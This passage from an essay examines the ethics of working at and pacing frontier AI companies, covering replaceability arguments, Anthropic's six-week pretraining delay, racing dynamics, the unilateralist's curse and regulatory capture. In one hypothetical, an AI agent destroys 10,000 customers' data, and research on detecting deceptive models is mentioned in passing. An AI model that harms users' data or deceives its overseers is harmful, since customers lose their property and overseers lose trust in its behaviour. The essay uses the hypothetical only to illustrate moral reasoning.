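One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against such companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had partly answered this. He wants safety research as well as restraint, and a company can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he also says he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do this when it would seriously damage its business. That is a large concession, because those are the cases where restraint matters most.

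Another reader, commenting on a second copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares. Someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith plans to live in a way that lets him afford the loss, which reduces the pressure to stay quiet, but declining the shares would have reduced it more.

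### George and the keener chemist

The best-known case of a replaceable worker comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist who needs work to support his family. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more eagerly.

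Suppose George would advance the weapons by 6 months and the keener chemist by 10, and r is the probability that the laboratory fills the post if George refuses. Taking the job then changes the total by

6 − 10 × r

months. If r is 90%, George prevents 3 months of progress. If r is 50%, he adds 1 month. The break-even point is 60%.

The formula doesn't account for where the keener chemist goes next. If he takes a job at another weapons laboratory that would otherwise have stayed empty, George's acceptance only adds his own 6 months to the total. Many AI companies also don't have a fixed number of jobs. A company that hires every researcher who is good enough will have one more if George accepts than if he refuses, so r is close to zero.

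Williams thought George could refuse the job even if accepting would have better consequences. A person's deepest commitments make up much of his life, and it is unreasonable to expect him to abandon them whenever other people's plans make that the choice with the best consequences. So George need not take the job, but the people the weapons might kill would be safer with a reluctant chemist doing it.

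In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, left Google and told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is weaker than George's argument, because George would slow the research down, whereas the excuse shows at most that Hinton's work made little difference. It may not show even that, since if others would have made the same discoveries two years later, Hinton brought everything that followed forward by two years.

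Replaceability also applies to good work. If another philosopher could shape Claude's character nearly as well, Carlsmith adds only the difference between his work and theirs. His argument holds only if the good he does is harder to replace than the harm he contributes to, so it matters that he considers himself unusually well suited to the job.

### When the reason for joining runs out

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up, and he left. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. They tested it about seven months after he left, and his leaving probably didn't change the date.

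Rotblat joined the bomb project for a reason that depended on a fact about Germany, and he resigned when that fact changed, even though his resignation had no effect on the bomb. Someone who joins an AI company because a more reckless developer might otherwise win should also be able to say what evidence would make them leave. A reader asked Carlsmith under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith writes in his post that such a time may come, and that he wishes he were more confident the company would act on it, but he does not say there how anyone would recognise it.

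### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

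The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how quickly AI will speed up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in this model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay probably has so little effect because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff keep improving their methods with the help of existing models, so a run that starts in January can begin from a better position than one that started in November.

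A delay of two or three days could still be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another 2.5 days of research would lower the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, which would save about 1.2 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. About 425,000 people die in 2.5 days, and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them, but the delay would still save more lives in expectation. This is true only if safety research makes progress in those days.

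The estimate also leaves out most of the reasons Amodei gave for the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying the model, that protection is valuable even if the model arrives on almost the same date.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic delayed the training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The cost of the delay is hard to judge, as it is for OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds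 had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

### Why Anthropic doesn't stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

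A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives numbers for a version of this argument. Suppose the transition to superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 66%.

That assumes Anthropic's presence doesn't change how the others behave. If it makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both chances by 10 percentage points, the overall figure falls to 56% and Anthropic should leave. The blogger Zvi similarly objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing itself. The argument depends on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured.

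There is some evidence from Chinese AI companies that what "would happen anyway" depends partly on what the leading companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, which weakens Amodei's first reason for not pausing.

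### One engineer among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 engineers build an agent that destroys 10,000 customers' data. One engineer wrote a component that a colleague would otherwise have written, so she says her work made no difference.

Jonathan Glover discussed such claims in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, 100 villagers are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans, when 100 bandits each steal a bowl. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done anything that any villager would notice. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the second raid, and proposed dividing the harm among those who caused it. Under that division, the engineer's share would be 10 lost databases.

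This is a good reply to someone who says her part was too small to matter, but a weaker one to someone who says a colleague would have done it. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept 100 beans, but the customers might have lost just as much data without the engineer. For cases like hers, Glover looked to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to divide a total effect among the people who produce it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that four people can rescue 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth rescuer would take your place. Counting shares favors the platform, because your share of the miners would be 25. But if you go elsewhere, all 110 people survive. By the same reasoning, the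 engineer should consider what would change if she left, not her share of the damage.

Parfit also thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, but together they killed him. Similarly, the engineers may have done wrong together if the agent would never have existed had they all refused. This is harder to apply to companies. As Carlsmith points out, some developers intend to carry on whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't assume that its choice will determine theirs.

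In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan describes a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25, so only every 25th purchase triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know where she stands in the sequence has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is one death on average. Similarly, if an AI company releases a new version after every 50 improvements, and each version destroys 50 customers' data, an engineer who adds one improvement causes one customer's data to be lost on average. If there is a 90% chance that a colleague would have made the same improvement just as quickly, that average falls to 0.1.

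This method is weak because companies keep spare capacity. If 20 finished improvements are always waiting, having one fewer may never delay a release, and the engineer's expected effect is much smaller than 1. She needs to know how her company works before she can use the average.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference. She argues that it helps if, when the person acts, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people do their part. On this view, the engineer helps to cause the harm if the project could still fail for lack of engineers, even if it would have succeeded without her. She doesn't help to cause it if the project has far more engineers than it needs.

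Anthropic's delay is easier to justify on Nefsky's view than by counting the days it gains. AI companies may fail to slow down together, and one reason could be that too few of them are willing to start. A six-week delay can help prevent that failure even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But Nefsky's view doesn't measure how much an act helps, so it can't show that six weeks is enough. To show that, Anthropic would still need an estimate like Kagan's of the chance that its example persuades the other companies.

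### Safety research that makes models more useful

Some safety research also speeds up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano helped to develop RLHF as a step towards safer AI. He is now on OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). RLHF later helped to make ChatGPT a success, and critics blamed it for intensifying the AI race.

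Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to try simple solutions before they could make progress on harder ones, and that companies could have made their models useful by other means, such as training them on examples of good answers. He also argued that if researchers had held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they realized what it could do.

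If companies could easily have used other methods instead of RLHF, then RLHF did little to speed up AI, but it may also have done little to make models behave better. This argument helps Christiano's case only if the research on RLHF taught people something about safety that the other methods would not have.

The trade-off is easy to calculate once the numbers are known. Suppose a technique cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%, as much as a year of other safety research would, but brings advanced AI forward by three months. Three months of other research would have cut the risk by only 2.6%, so the technique reduces the risk overall. If it brought advanced AI forward by two years, the lost research would have cut the risk by 19%, and the technique would do more harm than good.

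Glover's principle would give a safety researcher a share of both the benefits and the harm, which doesn't help much in choosing a project. Parfit's example of the miners suggests a more useful test. Companies will usually do the profitable part of the work anyway, so a researcher contributes most by doing what they would neglect. Kagan's calculation also applies, because even a small improvement might bring a release forward. If it has a 1% chance of doing so by 100 days, its expected effect is a release one day earlier. On Nefsky's view, the research helps if safety could still fail for lack of such work. This is more plausible for research on detecting deceptive models than for research on making chatbots more polite.

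### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous system may appear even if every developer means well and most refuse to release it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when any member of a group can act alone, someone will act more often than is best for everybody.

Suppose five developers can each release an unsafe system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance is 65%.

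*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. Suppose releasing a system would do 10 units of net harm, and the errors in developers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. On average, the most optimistic of five developers will then estimate a net benefit of about 1.6 units. A developer who finds that nobody else wants to release a system should take that as evidence that its own estimate of the net benefit is too high.

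*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, recommends a principle that discourages acting alone. One way to follow it is to let the group decide. The table shows how often five developers make each kind of mistake if each has a 10% chance of misjudging any system, safe or unsafe.

| Who has to judge the system safe | Chance of releasing an unsafe system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
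|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If releasing an unsafe system would be catastrophic and blocking a release would only be disappointing, it makes sense to require more than a simple majority. But the table makes every voting rule look safer than it is, because developers who rely on the same tests will make the same mistakes. If their errors were always identical, the chance of releasing an unsafe system would be 10% under all three rules.

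Conformity has also protected bad ideas, and people who defied a consensus have sometimes been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. The principle is most convincing for irreversible actions that endanger others. It doesn't count against Rotblat, who also went against his group, because leaving a project doesn't impose a new risk on anyone.

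### What the employees asked for

A pause works only if nearly all developers join it, because any one of them could release a dangerous system. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

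Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories only wanted the means to slow down later, although some reports made the letter sound like a demand for an immediate slowdown. They also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

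A joint agreement can help even if one developer refuses to join. Suppose four of the five agree to release a system only if at least three of them judge it safe, while the fifth decides alone. The chance of an unsafe release falls from 41% to about 10%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the outsider, so the agreement helps much less if the outsider is careless. If the outsider misjudged half of all unsafe systems, the chance would be about 50% even with the agreement.

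Repeated delays also achieve more than a single one. Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, more than 20 times as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay isn't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is still much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk.

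A joint limit also needs a measure that companies can't easily cheat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they understood them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that a company could get around the limit by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, because such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

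### Who would write the rules?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this charge against Amodei's proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

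The worry about costs is reasonable. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A law could avoid much of this burden on small companies by exempting developers whose models are far less capable than the best. The waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it would hurt the leading company most by giving its rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and neither obviously benefits Anthropic.

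The charge is strongest when it concerns the evaluators. Money and personal relationships connect many people in AI safety, though Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes too far in saying that Anthropic and people close to it control all the institutions that would do the checking. Mother Jones describes how four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that it could help competitors. Unlike bank examiners, METR also depends on the company's goodwill for access.

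A company that would profit from a safety rule may still be right that the rule is needed, but its self-interest is a reason not to let it choose its own inspectors. A government could charge every large developer a fee, use the money to pay evaluators it appoints, and give them a legal right to see the evidence that Anthropic was able to withhold from METR's readers.
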